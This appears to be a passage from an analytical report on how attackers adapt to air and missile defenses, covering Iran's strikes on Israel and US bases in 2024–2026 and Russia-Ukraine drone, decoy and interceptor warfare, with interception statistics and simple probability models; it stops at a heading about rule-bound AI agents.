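| April 13–14, 2024 | about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | 99% | a few ballistic missiles, with light damage to an airbase |
| October 1, 2024 | about 180 ballistic missiles | most, with no exact rate | around 30 impacts at one airbase, counted by outside analysts |
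| June 13–24, 2025 | about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones | 86% of the missiles | more than 30 hits on built-up areas or important sites |

In April 2024 Iran timed slow drones, faster cruise missiles and ballistic missiles to reach Israel at about the same time. The drones were in the air for hours, which gave Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan time to shoot them down before they arrived. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own, so the 99 percent interception rate probably overstates how well the defense performed.

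In October Iran left out the slow weapons and fired only ballistic missiles, which reach Israel in minutes. This is good evidence that Iran had learned from April, but the lesson was that drones give warning, which Iran could learn without knowing any engagement rule. Analysts could not tell from satellite pictures of the Nevatim airbase whether the missiles there had overwhelmed the defense or whether Israel had accepted craters on the base to keep interceptors for missiles heading toward cities. The craters would look the same in both cases. An Iranian planner trying to learn Israel's engagement rule from the results would have had the same trouble.

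The 2025 war began with Israeli strikes on Iran, including its missile launchers. Iranian salvos shrank as the war went on, yet by several independent counts a growing share of the missiles got through. Iran may have improved its timing and choice of missiles, Israel may have begun to save interceptors, or both may have happened. It is not possible to tell which from the published totals.

### The first weeks of the 2026 war

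On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel and most of its Arab neighbors, several of which host American forces. Armstrong (2026) counted 282 missiles and 833 drones fired at eight Arab countries in the first weekend. Three Patriot interceptors missed one missile, which reportedly struck the Al Udeid airbase in Qatar. Kuwaiti air defenses also shot down three American fighter jets by mistake.

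Iran had launched at least 5,400 missiles and drones by late March, according to a second April article by Armstrong (2026). Less than a tenth went to Israel, which faced about 450 missiles in four weeks and reported intercepting 92 percent of them. At least nine large warheads and 150 small bombs from cluster warheads hit populated areas, and 20 people died. The United Arab Emirates counted 378 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,835 drones. It claimed to have intercepted 99 percent of missiles and 94 percent of drones, but those rates cover only the period up to March 10.

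Armstrong infers from the Israeli numbers that almost all the Iranian missiles were accurate enough to need interception. The impact-point filter therefore saved few interceptors against Iran, although it let Israel ignore more than half of the rockets from Gaza. Iran achieved this with better guidance, which would have helped against any defense.

The American and Israeli governments responded to worries about their defenses by saying that they had destroyed 75 percent of Iran's launchers in the first week and reduced its missile fire by 90 percent by the second. The rate of fire did fall steeply, but Armstrong found that deaths per projectile in the Arab countries hardly changed from week to week. In Israel they were highest in the third week.

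A drop in launches is also poor evidence that the attacker is running out of missiles. *The Washington Post* reported in May that American intelligence believed Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles (*U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show*, carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*). On the night of June 7, after a ceasefire had ended 40 days of heavy fighting, Iran fired only 11 missiles at Israel. Israeli military intelligence estimated that Iran still had more than 1,000 that could reach the country, according to Heller's report for Israel's Channel 13 (*המערך שוקם, המטחים הצטמצמו*, 2026).

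### Dimona and Arad

Late on March 21, Iranian missiles hit Dimona, the city nearest Israel's main nuclear facility, and nearby Arad, wounding dozens of people. Israel had failed in both attempts to stop them with David's Sling, a system designed for heavy rockets and cruise missiles and recently upgraded to deal with some ballistic missiles.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article republished by Mint, that Israel was rationing its best interceptors. Israel had started the war with a stock of Arrows reduced by the fighting in June 2025, and nobody knew how long Iran would keep firing. Officials had to decide whether to shoot down each incoming missile or let it fall on empty ground, and which interceptor to use, while considering what might arrive in the following days. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defenses, said the attempt to stretch David's Sling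 "works well in some areas, and in others it doesn't".

Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* explains that the commander of the air force sets this policy and the air-defense crews apply it. An Arrow 3 costs about twice as much as a David's Sling interceptor by Ynet's figures, but officials said the choice that night had more to do with reserves than with money. One official said Israel had ordered the interceptors it was firing two or three years earlier, so no engagement policy could have increased the supply in March.

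The air force denied that the two hits revealed a systemic failure, saying that Iran had fired missiles of the same family before and that David's Sling had intercepted them. Two failures in one evening could be chance. If interceptors work 80 percent of the time, face two missiles a night and fail independently, both missiles will get through on 4 percent of nights, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 nights is 56 percent. But these two missiles were of the same type and met the same newly modified system on the same evening, so they may well have got through for a shared reason, and the air force published nothing that would rule this out.

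Other Israeli security officials criticized the policy itself. When an interceptor hits a missile high above the atmosphere, most of the debris burns up on the way down. A lower interception scatters fragments over the country, and a missile with a cluster warhead may already have released its bombs. Claimed interception rates don't count this damage, so even a rate above 90 percent may not reflect the harm from relying on a lower tier.

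Rationing the best interceptors may have been reasonable. Suppose the best interceptor stops 90 percent of missiles and the second-best stops 70 percent. Using the second-best lets through 0.2 more missiles on average but keeps one of the best in reserve. If that interceptor is later fired at a missile that would otherwise face no defense, it stops 0.9 missiles on average. Saving it is the better choice if the chance of this happening is above 0.2/0.9, or 22 percent. In the fourth week of a war with no end in sight, a commander could reasonably think the chance was higher.

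Figures in *The Washington Post* suggest that the shortage was also partly a matter of choice. The United States had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 Standard missiles to defend Israel, while Israel had fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 David's Sling interceptors, some of them at targets from Yemen and Lebanon. Officials told the newspaper the two countries had agreed beforehand that American systems would engage most of the ballistic missiles. The Pentagon said both countries had shared the work fairly.

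Iran could have caused all of this by firing enough missiles for long enough. No public evidence suggests that it knew which interceptor Israel would use against the missiles over Dimona and Arad. Israel had also stopped reporting the size of each barrage, the number of interceptions and the systems it used, which made this harder to learn.

### What Iran changed

TRT World, Turkey's state broadcaster, described Iran's campaign in March as a deliberate combination of weapons. It said Iran fired older missiles in large numbers to use up interceptors, newer ones that can maneuver on the way down to get past them, and drones to keep up the pressure. The broadcaster counted about 54 waves in the first 15 days and cited open-source estimates of 750 to 1,100 ballistic missiles and 2,800 to 3,200 drones. Iran claimed about 700 missiles and 3,600 drones. The combination is well documented, but the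 purpose TRT World gives each weapon is an analyst's inference. A country that has both old and new missiles and expects to lose its launchers to bombing might fire the same combination without that plan.

Cluster warheads exploit a known limit of the defense. Once a missile releases its dozens of small bombs, crews can intercept a few at most, so they have to hit the missile before then. Israel's army first reported such a warhead in June 2025, and Iran used them often in 2026. They work better when the defender is saving its highest-reaching interceptors, so an enemy who knew about the rationing would have had good reason to send more cluster warheads. But Iran was already using cluster warheads early in March, weeks before anyone reported the rationing. Each bomb is much weaker than a single large warhead, so Iran gave up some destructive power to get past the defense.

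A late turn by a maneuvering missile spoils the battery's predictions of where the interceptor will meet it and where it will land. An attacker can see the value of a turn just by knowing that interceptors depend on prediction, without having the defender's map or priority list. Russia has also altered its missiles during its war against Ukraine. Israeli officers said in March that they already knew every type of weapon Iran had used, so any surprise lay in how Iran combined them.

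The best evidence of what Iran learned concerns the locations of targets. Its missiles kept hitting precise targets, including American military aircraft parked beside runways, and Armstrong thinks Russian intelligence and Chinese technology probably helped. Iran also aimed at the radars that batteries depend on, and American officials said a drone damaged at least one THAAD system in Jordan. Destroying a radar weakens a battery whatever its engagement rules. An attacker has to know a radar's current location to hit it, so defenders can protect themselves by moving radars, hiding them and adding spares. Syria could have done this in the Bekaa Valley, and rewriting the firing rules would have helped much less.

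### The strike in Jordan and the missiles left alone

In July the United States and Iran began to fight over control of the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran again attacked American bases. *The New York Times* described five days of drone and missile waves against three bases in Jordan, some including missiles that could suddenly change course, which forced American crews to fire scarce Patriot interceptors. The Jerusalem Post's summary of that report, *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East*, dates the attacks to June, but the *Times* report itself puts them in July, which fits the rest of the record better.

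On July 17 a missile hit a housing unit at the Muwaffaq Salti airbase in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American forces had shot down almost all the missiles and that one had got through. But an official quoted in The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* said that Iran had overwhelmed the defenses with a mixture of attack drones and advanced missiles, some of which it could steer. The official also said that Iran had struck nine or more outposts since July 9 and significantly damaged several of them.

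A missile can get through a defense without the attacker using a new tactic. If a defense stops 97 percent of missiles and the enemy fires 100 over several days, three will get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 5 percent. To show that Iran had learned to exploit a rule, investigators would need to know whether the fatal missile changed course, whether the crews fired at it and what else they were engaging at the time, and nobody has released that information.

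The same official confirmed an NBC News report that American forces were no longer trying to shoot down every incoming missile and drone. Munitions stocks had fallen so low that crews let some through, but only if commanders judged that the strike would not endanger American lives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions* likewise mentions reports that protecting troops took priority over protecting runways and infrastructure.

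This is preferential defense, which here protects people at the expense of other targets. Suppose a base has eight interceptors that each work 80 percent of the time, and two missiles are heading for its barracks and six for its runway.

| Policy | Average hits on barracks | Average hits on runway | Interceptors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor for each missile | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Two for each missile aimed at the barracks, none for the others | 0.08 | 6 | 4 |

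An enemy who knows about the second policy can send all eight missiles at the runway and hit it every time without drawing a single interceptor, while leaving the barracks alone. A commander who values soldiers far more than the runway might accept this openly, much as the defender in the two-site game steered attacks toward the site it valued less. The policy becomes dangerous if the map of where people are is wrong. Soldiers move around, so some may be sleeping in a building marked as empty.

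Iran could not have read about this policy before the strike in Jordan, because NBC published its report a week afterward. It might have noticed that some missiles met no resistance, but an overloaded battery or an empty launcher could also explain that. The United States suspended its bombing the day after the report. When Iran fired several missiles on July 28, US Central Command said that its forces had intercepted all of them (Finley, 2026, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*). By July 31, Jordan had intercepted missiles on two consecutive days and a strike had killed one person in Kuwait (CBS News, *Iran conflict expands as Senate again rejects effort*). A few days of fighting are not enough to show whether Iran had shifted to targets that the Americans would leave undefended.

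### Guessing at the stock

American newspapers and research institutes regularly published estimates of how many interceptors remained, and Iranian planners could read them.

| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, April 2026 | more than 1,200 used | not given |
| US officials, May | not given | more than 200 used for Israel, about half the stock |
| CSIS, late July | fewer than 1,000 left | about 250 left |
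| Press reports, early August | about half used | nearly 80% used |
| *New York Times* source, August | fewer than 1,700 left | not given |

*The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) gives the April figure, *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?* (Goff, 2026) gives the early August figure, and *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* (Park) gives the CSIS estimate. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 200 THAAD interceptors were half the stock in spring, the stock was about 400, and using 80 percent of it would leave about 80 instead of 250. The sources may be counting different versions of the missiles or treating deliveries differently.

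Such estimates suggest to an attacker that a long campaign of cheap drones is worthwhile and that the defender will probably start firing one interceptor where it used to fire two. They are not much help on a given night, because the total covers American forces around the world. Someone attacking a base in Jordan would need to know how many interceptors are in the launchers there, and no newspaper published that number.

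Forecasts of when interceptors would run out were also too early. In March, Armstrong expected the American military to start running short in about four weeks and cited a report that Qatar had enough interceptors for only four days. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London thought that American forces were about a month from running out of THAAD interceptors. CSIS estimated that they still had about 250 at the end of July. Iran had slowed its fire, the defenders had become more selective, and the April ceasefire had come before the interceptors ran out. How long interceptors last depends on both sides' choices, so extrapolating from the first two weeks of a war is a poor way to predict when they will run out.

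Park describes interception rates as high though not perfect, and says the attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but could not reduce American and allied operations. Iran was also launching at a lower rate in July than before the ceasefire. But he expects diminished stocks to force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed, and President Donald Trump said the country had "far more munitions than anyone in the world". General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, had warned in private that a return to heavy fighting could reduce the interceptors in the region to a dangerous level. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general interviewed by Crissy, cautioned that outsiders could not know whether the supply of interceptors had been the deciding factor in the July pause.

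### Rebuilding, August to December 2026

Both sides used the quieter months that followed to restock. In September, the chairman of Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Arrow, said that long missile wars put constant pressure on supplies even with production lines running around the clock (Eichner, 2026, *'I'll never sleep soundly'*). By contrast, the head of Rafael, which makes Iron Dome, said in October that Israel had more of that system's interceptors than before the wars with Iran, although crews had fired thousands (UA.News, *Rafael says Tamir stockpiles grew after wars with Iran*). Rafael was promoting its products at a trade show at the time. If the claim is true, the shortage in March was confined to the upper tiers, where each interceptor is expensive and slow to make.

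Israel also decided to rely more on David's Sling, the system that had failed over Dimona and Arad, and by November had extended its range again. An air force investigator said that the country could now counter a wider variety of ballistic missiles and withstand weeks of sustained attack, according to NDTV's *Hit By Iran War, Israel Pivots To Cheaper Air Defence*. The officer also said that data from the war had let the military upgrade its systems, sometimes within days. Such quick upgrades can also make the defenses harder to exploit, because whatever Iran had learned in March about how David's Sling behaved may have been wrong by April. The officer did not say how the new version had performed in tests, and it has not faced a large attack since.

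Iran had recovered too. In mid-November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American intelligence estimated Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. Analysts had put its stock at around 2,500 before the war. Small exchanges of fire with American forces continued that month, and Trump was considering whether to join Israel in larger strikes.

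On December 2 Israel announced the first successful flight test of Arrow 4, which will eventually replace Arrow 2. Officials did not say when the test took place or whether the missile intercepted anything (Newdick 2026, *Israel's Arrow 4 Next-Generation Missile Defense Interceptor Has Been Tested*).

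## Combat record in Ukraine and Russia, 2022 to 2026

Russia has attacked Ukraine from the air on most nights for years, and Ukraine increasingly does the same to Russia, whereas Iran's attacks on Israel and the Gulf came in bursts with long pauses between them. Russia and Ukraine have each had hundreds of chances to watch the other's defenses and change their methods. Their war therefore provides the best available record of how fast attackers and defenders adapt, although nearly all the numbers come from the two governments.

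In September and October 2022, Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode when they hit their targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. In October 2026, it claimed to have shot down more than 8,000 drones and missiles. It defends itself with a mix of missile batteries, guns, fighter jets, helicopters, jammers and crews who fly small drones into bigger ones. People still make many of the decisions to fire, so only part of this record concerns automated rules.

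### Decoys and dummy missiles

Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its attacks since 2024, according to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parody. Each costs less than $10,000 and carries a reflector that gives it a radar echo much like an armed Shahed's. Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up half the drones in Russian swarms. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence expected Russia to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026.

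In early 2025, Parody decoy drones worked well against guns that relied on radar. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) summarizes an investigation in which the Ukrainian outlet Texty found that a Parody could look like a large transport plane on radar. Gunners sometimes fired 30 or 40 programmable shells at one drone and missed, spending up to $360,000 at about $9,000 a shell. Helicopter crews did much better because they could see targets through thermal cameras, and some shot down 150 or more drones in two months. But Ukraine had too few helicopters to cover all the routes.

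In December 2025, observers began to see Shaheds carrying dummy air-to-air missiles. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, thinks Russia wanted to frighten aircrews and attract their attention, according to Dagens, a news site relaying a Polish report. Some Shaheds carry real missiles, so aircrews can't ignore a missile they see on one.

A few real missiles can make many dummies effective. Suppose losing a helicopter is 200 times as bad as letting one drone through, and a real missile hits the helicopter one time in four. Attacking the drone is then worthwhile only if fewer than 2 percent of the visible missiles are real, since 0.02 × 0.25 × 200 = 1. If one in 50 is real, a crew following this calculation will stay away from 49 drones carrying dummies to avoid one carrying a real missile. Nobody has published evidence of how often the dummies actually kept Ukrainian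 crews away.

Russia has also begun to arm its decoys. A new version, the Gerbera-2, carries a small warhead and cameras for spotting interceptors, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24. A rule to ignore Gerberas saved ammunition while they were unarmed, but it would now let warheads through, because it depends on a feature of the decoy that Russia can change.

Some new tactics fail. In July 2025 Russia began sending drones and missiles around Kyiv at different heights so that they could approach the city from all sides. USAID OIG's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), an inspectors' report to the US Congress, cites press accounts that the change did not get significantly more of them to their targets. In its figures, 67 of 355 drones (19 percent) evaded the defenses in one attack in late May, compared with 17 of 728 (2 percent) in an attack in July.

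### Interceptor drones, and the jets that outran them

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, calculated that Ukraine stopped 80 percent of Russian drones in October 2025, the lowest share since early 2024. About 1,077 drones got through that month, compared with fewer than 100 in February. The foundation also cites a press report that Russia had improved the timing of its attacks by continually tracking where Ukrainian batteries were and how long they took to reload. If so, Russia was learning the current state of the defenses as well as their engagement rules. But Russia was also launching far more drones, which would have increased the number getting through anyway.

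Ukraine responded with interceptor drones. A radar team finds a Shahed and directs a crew toward it. The crew launches a small drone, uses its camera to look for the Shahed, and then rams the Shahed or detonates the drone beside it. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Interceptor crews flew 55 percent more missions in March 2026 than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types, according to Texty's *A war of drones* (2026).

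Texty charts launches and shoot-downs by week. A summary of its analysis, *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), gives 57,549 drones launched from January to October, with a monthly peak of 8,100 in May. The Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA's separate monthly count is close to Texty's for May. The percentages below follow from its totals, which include decoys.

| Month, 2026 | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Not stopped |
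|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 94% | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 92% | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 90% | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 86% | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 87% | 863 |
| October | 6,076 | 5,294 | 87% | 782 |

Russia launched 21 percent fewer drones in September than in May, but 70 percent more of them got past the defenses. The main reason was a switch to jet-powered drones, which fly about three times as fast as ordinary Shaheds and which most interceptor drones cannot catch. Ukraine recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). Russia launched about 350 in June 2026, 1,500 in July and more than 2,500 in August.

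Drone crews told Moskalenko (2026, *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*) that Russia had switched to faster Shaheds mainly because Ukraine had become so good at stopping the slower type. Russia did not need to know any engagement rule to do this, because it could see that most of its drones were failing and that the interceptors were slow. Changing the rules for using those interceptors would not have made them fast enough to catch the new drones.

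Russia also changed the pattern of its attacks. In late August it was sending jet-powered drones in groups of three or four, and sometimes as many as ten, about every half hour, according to Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Each small group sets off the sirens, and on August 27 Kyiv had 13 alerts totaling 15 hours. Shops closed several times a day and many people slept in shelters. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia was trying to wear people down. An attacker with that aim may accept fewer hits in exchange for more disruption. In the simple timing model, spreading an attack out can only help the defense, but a model that counts only the weapons that get through would miss this disruption.

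The slower drones remain useful to Russia in bad weather because interceptor crews have to see their target. Moskalenko reports, citing those crews, that Russia seems to time launches for conditions in which interceptors work poorly. Both sides can predict this weakness from weather forecasts. Russia also returns to routes it abandoned after heavy losses to check whether the defenses there have weakened. The defender can respond only by keeping old defenses in place after the threat seems to have moved elsewhere.

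### Three totals for one month

Ukraine's results for October 2026 look quite different depending on who counted and what they included.

| Count | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBOZ.UA, armed drones and decoys | 6,076 | 5,294 | 87% |
| Air force, armed drones and decoys | more than 8,700 | 7,143 | about 82% |
| General Staff, armed drones only | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% |

The air force's launch figure is the sum of two rounded totals that its spokesman gave on national television, as Channel 24 reported. Its figure for the number destroyed comes from UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026), and the General Staff's figures come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

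Decoys account for most of the difference between the last two rows. Subtracting one row from the other leaves roughly 2,200 decoys, nearly all of which Ukraine counted as destroyed. Including them raises the success rate from 75 to 82 percent but doesn't mean that more buildings were protected. It also makes trends misleading, because if Russia replaces decoys with armed jets, the published rate will fall even if Ukraine stops each type as often as before. This may explain part of the decline since May.

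OBOZ.UA's total is probably lower because it leaves out many daytime attacks. Ukraine reports overnight attacks separately, and on November 1 it claimed 280 drones during the day and 154 that night. Daytime attacks have often been mostly jets, which are harder to stop, so the monthly table may overstate Ukraine's success since the summer.

Even a single night's report is provisional. UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 139 drones* (2026) says that on the morning of November 30 Ukraine reported stopping 104 of 139 drones while up to ten were still in the air. Ukraine also reported hits at 22 places and falling debris at 11 others. A drone that has disappeared from radar may have crashed, lost its way because of jamming, or reached its target unseen. Two crews may also claim the same drone. Governments have reasons to exaggerate successes to reassure the public, or to stress failures when asking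 allies for missiles.

Outside analysts also disagree about Ukraine's interception rate. CSIS estimated that Ukraine intercepted about 64 percent of Shaheds in the first ten months of 2025, down from 68 percent in 2024, according to *In 10 months, Russia launched more than 44,000 "Shaheds"* (2025). *Russia intensifies drone strikes on Ukraine ninefold, NYT reports* (2025), from Novyny.LIVE, says *The New York Times* used air force data to calculate rates of 88 percent for 2025 and 93 percent for the same part of 2024. The *Times* included jammed drones and decoys, which may explain much of the gap. Both found a decline of about four or five points, so the decline is more certain than the rates themselves.

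Texty reconstructed drone flight paths over Kyiv without relying on shoot-down claims, using reports from volunteers and others who track drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026). From August 1 to October 20, 2026, it found more than 630 drones over the city, about twice as many as in the same period of 2025, and they flew more than four times as far in total. The fourfold increase in distance is strong evidence that the jets got through more often, although the trackers may also have become better at their work.

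### How long a fix lasts

Interceptor drones and the jets that Russia sent against them make up one cycle of adaptation that outsiders can date fairly well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | A shortage still limits Ukraine's interceptor drones |
| March 2026 | Interceptor missions rise 55 percent in a month |
| May | Russia launches a record number of drones and Ukraine stops about 94 percent |
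| July | Russia launches 1,500 jet-powered drones, perhaps a third of its total |
| August 21 | Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor enters service |
| October | Russia launches more than 4,000 jets and Ukraine stops 66 percent of them |
| November 22–28 | Jets make up nearly 60 percent of launches and Ukraine stops 77 percent of them |

The first date comes from the Kyiv Independent's *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine’s interceptor drones from blocking out Russia’s Shaheds*, and the last from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

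Russia took about four months to develop a substantial answer to Ukraine's interceptors, counting from March, when the interceptors were expanding quickly, to July, when the jet drones arrived in large numbers. Ukraine took longer to respond, and in late November it was still stopping a smaller share of the jet drones than of other drones. The rise from 66 to 77 percent suggests that its new methods were working, but a single good week in November is weak evidence of a lasting improvement.

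The four months understate how long Russia needed, because it already had the design. It had used jet-powered drones in 2025, before interceptors were common, and spent the following months expanding production. Ukraine had warning, since Beskrestnov predicted in May that Russia would respond to the interceptors with jets (Euromaidan Press). *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that in early June a Ukrainian company shot down a Russian drone with a jet-powered interceptor, though the target was not a jet. Texty blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. An engineer told the Kyiv Independent that the slow arrival of the jets had given his team time to build prototypes. Both accounts can be true, because after a prototype is built, someone must still order and deliver thousands of interceptors to protect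 a city.

The interceptors also remained useful against slower drones after the first four months. Ukraine stopped 89 percent of ordinary armed Shaheds in October and 91 percent of all non-jet drones in the last full week of November. Russia knew exactly how the interceptors worked but still could not get many slow drones past them in good weather. It had to use a more expensive and complicated drone, and the total number it launched fell. A defense can therefore remain useful after the enemy has learned to avoid it, because it closes off the cheapest way to attack. The Prim-Read defense does this by setting a minimum price that the attacker must pay for a given amount of damage.

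Adaptation took different amounts of time in other cases. British foil lost most of its surprise over Hamburg in less than a week because the Germans could send up fighters that did not need radar. Russia's dummy missiles appeared about seven months after the reports of helicopter successes, though nobody has shown that one led to the other. A side that only has to change its orders or software can usually respond faster than one that needs a new engine and a factory.

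### Missiles that turn, and a shortage of Patriots

Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system to stop ballistic missiles. According to USAID OIG, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told inspectors that Ukraine was struggling to use it consistently because Russian missiles had become able to maneuver in flight. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on June 28, 2025, and seven of 13 on July 9.

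In October the *Financial Times* reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. A former Ukrainian official called the modified missiles a "game-changer", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). But deliveries of American interceptors had slowed at the same time, so a shortage of interceptors may also have lowered the rate.

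RUSI's *Iskander* (2025) is the most careful analysis. The table uses its totals for Russia's Iskander missiles, which include the similar North Korean KN-23 except in October.

| Period in 2025 | Fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1–24 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On these numbers, the collapse in autumn returned Ukraine to roughly its spring level. Summer was the unusual period, mostly because of a few good nights. Of the 67 missiles Ukraine shot down, 52 were in just six attacks, and in 36 of the 50 attacks it shot down none. Ukraine also has only about six Patriot batteries, so many missiles never came within reach of one. However, RUSI does see a longer decline since 2024, including at places where it knew a Patriot was present.

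This all-or-nothing pattern makes an attack more likely to fail completely, even when the average interception rate is the same. Suppose a defense stops a quarter of missiles on average and the attacker fires four at a command post. If each interception is independent, the chance that all four are stopped is 0.4 percent. If the defense stops either all of them or none, the chance is 25 percent, a much greater risk for an attacker who must destroy the target on the first night. RUSI points out that this risk means little to Russia in Ukraine, where it can try again, but would mean more in a war with NATO.

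RUSI considers several causes without settling on one. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, which would let them turn more sharply near the target. It may also have improved the decoys that the missiles release. Larger salvos are an unlikely explanation, since Ukraine seems to have done better when more missiles arrived. Russia could have worked out the steeper path from ordinary physics, but designing a decoy that deceives an interceptor's radar probably requires some knowledge of how the radar processes signals. The fall in interceptions is therefore evidence that Russia had studied the defense closely only if the decoys are responsible.

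A year later the interception rate was low again. Ukraine claimed to have intercepted 11 Iskander or KN-23 missiles in October 2026, when Russia fired about 150 ballistic missiles in all. The air force's spokesman attributed the low rate to a lack of the most capable Patriot interceptors. Better-stocked batteries might have intercepted more of the same missiles.

### Ukrainian decoys over Russia

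Ukraine uses decoys similarly. A field commander told CNN that his forces send large groups of drones, only some of which carry explosives, according to a secondhand account in Dagens from July 2026. Some of the decoys have jet engines and resemble cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. The decoys are meant to make Russian batteries fire expensive missiles and switch on their radars, which reveals the batteries' positions and opens a path for the armed drones that follow. Israel used this tactic against Syria in 1982, as did the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991. Russian crews surely know those cases, but they still have to respond because the armed drones will set fire to targets such as refineries if they get through.

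Russia's defense ministry announces every morning how many drones it has shot down. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up these announcements to more than 122,000 drones from January to November. The ministry claimed a record 1,336 on the night before November 16 and 1,441 the following night. On December 3 it claimed 1,762, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia says it shot down 1,762 drones in 24 hours*, but that figure covers a full day and is not comparable with the nightly records.

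Nobody outside the ministry has verified these numbers, and Russia does not say how many drones got through, so a record number of shoot-downs can mean either that the defense is improving or that Ukraine sent more drones. If a third of the 1,441 were decoys, Russia used some of its defenses on them, as Ukraine intended, and reported those shoot-downs as successes.

Thomas Withington, an air-defense specialist at RUSI, told the Associated Press that Russia's systems "by and large have given up their secrets" after years of fighting (ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026)). He argues that they become easier to defeat as Ukraine learns more about them. This is plausible because Ukraine has watched these systems respond to many thousands of drones and has long operated older Soviet-designed ones itself.

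The published figures are not enough to tell whether learning helped Ukraine get more drones through. Withington's own rule of thumb is that 10 percent of drones get through. Kommersant's daily average of drones shot down rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 in November. At a constant 10 percent, the number getting through would have risen from about 13 a day to about 60, even if Ukraine had learned nothing. Withington also notes that Russia is too large to defend everywhere, that its systems were meant mainly for aircraft and missiles, and that refineries are big targets. Showing that learning also mattered would require evidence that a larger share of drones got through the same defenses, and neither side publishes the figures needed to check.

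### Deceiving a machine

Maurin argues that military deception should now target "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" as well as the enemy commander. Automation could make deception more rewarding. A decoy that fools one copy of a classifier is likely to fool every other copy, whereas human crews vary. A machine also reacts the same way each time, so the deceiver can plan around it. But the defender can correct every copy with one update, and Maurin accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake. A new decoy may therefore work very well for a short time.

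Maurin's best example involves people. In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, Ukrainians using a drone saw soldiers come out of a bunker to check, which showed that the Russians held the trench and were listening. Maurin says that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed. He founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

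Experience from early 2025 partly supports him. Radar-directed guns wasted dozens of shells on wooden drones, while helicopter crews who could see their targets did much better. But the reports do not distinguish software errors from errors by gunners who trusted the software, and the helicopter crews also had the advantage of getting close.

Later events weaken Maurin's argument somewhat. A decoy that costs nearly $10,000 is a good trade if it draws a missile worth several hundred thousand dollars, but a poor one if it draws a $2,500 interceptor drone. Even three of those interceptors would cost less than the decoy, though using them would still take up the crews' time. And when Ukraine became good at stopping slow drones, Russia focused on faster ones. By the subtraction above, decoys made up roughly a quarter of the drones Russia launched in October 2026, compared with the half that Maurin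 cites for earlier swarms. On the night before November 30, 109 of the 139 drones were jet-powered, so at most 22 percent were decoys.

The combat record is still a poor test of deception against machines, because the defense that made decoys less worthwhile relied on a person looking through a camera before each interception. Ukraine has begun introducing automated systems in its mobile gun teams. If those teams waste more ammunition on decoys than teams with human gunners facing the same attacks, Maurin will have the evidence he now lacks.

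## What carries over to rule-bound AI agents

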